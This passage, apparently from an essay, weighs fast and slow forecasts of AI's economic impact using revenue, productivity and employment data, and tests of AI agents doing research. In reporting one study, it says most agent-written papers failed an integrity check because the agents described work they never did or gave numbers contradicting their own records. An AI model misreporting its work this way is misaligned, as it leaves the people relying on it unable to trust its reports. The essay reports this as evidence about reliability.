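*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, even though its forecasts were too fast on most other measures. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Customers' willingness to pay for AI is evidence that it is useful outside tests. But revenue doesn't measure how much more those customers produce, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

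Todd's forecast that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027, which could still be on track, has the share doubling in one to two years. METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon is less than four months. At Todd's rate, four doublings would take the share from 5.7% to 91%, so AI would help with nearly all work after roughly four to eight years, or somewhat later if adoption slowed as it approached the maximum. That is too fast to explain the "decades" in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast by itself, so most of the delay they predict must come from reorganising work.

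Productivity figures suggest that widespread use of AI may not be enough for transformative change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but according to Narayanan it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that people produced about 25% more in the hours when they used AI. At that rate, using AI for 5.7% of work would raise productivity by about 1.4%, and using it for all work would raise it by 25%. A 25% gain would be very large for a single technology, but tiny next to the gains from the industrial revolution. Transformative change would require AI to add much more per hour, probably by doing whole jobs instead of helping with them. The estimate predates agents that can work for hours unaided, so the gain per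 hour may have risen since.

Aggregate employment data do not yet reflect immediate job losses from AI, according to Goodger and Wierzbicka's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The paper cites the Budget Lab at Yale University, which tracks the American labour market, and a 2026 working paper from Denmark's central bank that uses monthly administrative records. Aggregate data can hide losses in particular groups, such as first-time job seekers, and Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts that the effects will be uneven.

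Predicting job losses from AI's capabilities alone can go wrong, as it did in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan, the profession is now projected to grow for decades, and the reason doesn't seem to be that researchers have found something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, AI could match workers on every task researchers know how to test and still not replace them.

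### Whether AI could do the adopting

All these delays occur because people and organisations have to adapt to a technology that cannot adapt to them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI, unlike earlier technologies, may adapt itself to the job. A sufficiently capable AI could learn an office's software and unwritten habits as a new employee does, so the employer would have little to reorganise.

Reasoning models are a small example. Users ignored them for almost a year, until GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. Their use then rose dramatically. A better product removed this obstacle in a day, although the obstacle had seemed to be slow human learning. It was easy to remove because nobody had to trust the AI with a new responsibility or change a law.

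Competition could also speed up change. Even if most employers adopt AI slowly, a few fast adopters could take their customers, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws. New firms could organise their work around AI from the start. This argument is strongest for services that people can buy online from anyone, such as software, and weakest where firms need a licence or have to work through a hospital or court to serve customers. In law and scientific research, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some of the gains to be lost to an arms race in which rivals produce more of the same work without creating more value for society.

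In the forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, AI companies avoid slow institutions in another way, by automating their own research, which they can do without waiting for hospitals or governments. If the resulting acceleration compounds, they could have AI that outperforms experts in every field before most employers have finished adopting today's AI. These companies already use AI heavily. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that comes to almost $6 million per person, far more than an ordinary employer could pay.

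AI does much worse on whole research projects than on separate tasks, so researchers' enthusiastic use of it doesn't mean it can replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had leading models try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed with others.

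Kapoor and colleagues cite a similar failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two machine-learning papers, and researchers who had written their own papers on the same subjects scored these 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of experiments, the lack of anything new and the unreadable prose. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

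*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test in other sciences, in which nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. Missing one condition was enough to fail, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. An employer who handed research over to such a system would have to check everything it produced, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of reliability problem to slow adoption.

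These failures don't rule out faster progress while people still direct the research, but they suggest that AI companies remain subject to human limits for now. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Observations that would separate the two views

New benchmark records won't settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect them too. Little economic change in 2027 won't settle it either, because even in *AI 2027*, AI takes over the economy only a year or two after superintelligence arrives.

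Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that once AI can do most of a job reliably and at a reasonable price, employers will still keep most of their staff for years and change their routines gradually. If AI can instead do the work of adoption itself, small new firms should at that point quickly take customers from established ones, and the time between a capability's arrival and its widespread use should shrink with each generation of AI. Software is a good place to test these predictions first, because AI is already strong there and few laws restrict who can write it.

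Participants in a Brussels workshop described by Goodger and Wierzbicka chose four indicators to watch: vacancies for junior staff, AI use by occupation, changes in how firms are organised, and workers' share of GDP. Junior vacancies might fall early, but they also fall in an ordinary downturn. A sharp drop in workers' share of GDP would be stronger evidence that firms were replacing labour, especially if output were growing unusually fast. AI companies own much of the reliable data on AI use, so Goodger and Wierzbicka want the law to give researchers access to it.

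Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would face its hardest test if agents inside the AI companies started to produce research that experts accept, and progress kept accelerating after people stopped directing the work. If productivity in the wider economy were still growing at its usual rate five years later, the argument would have passed that test. If AI never automates research, slow economic change will be much weaker evidence for their view, because AI's own limits could explain it.
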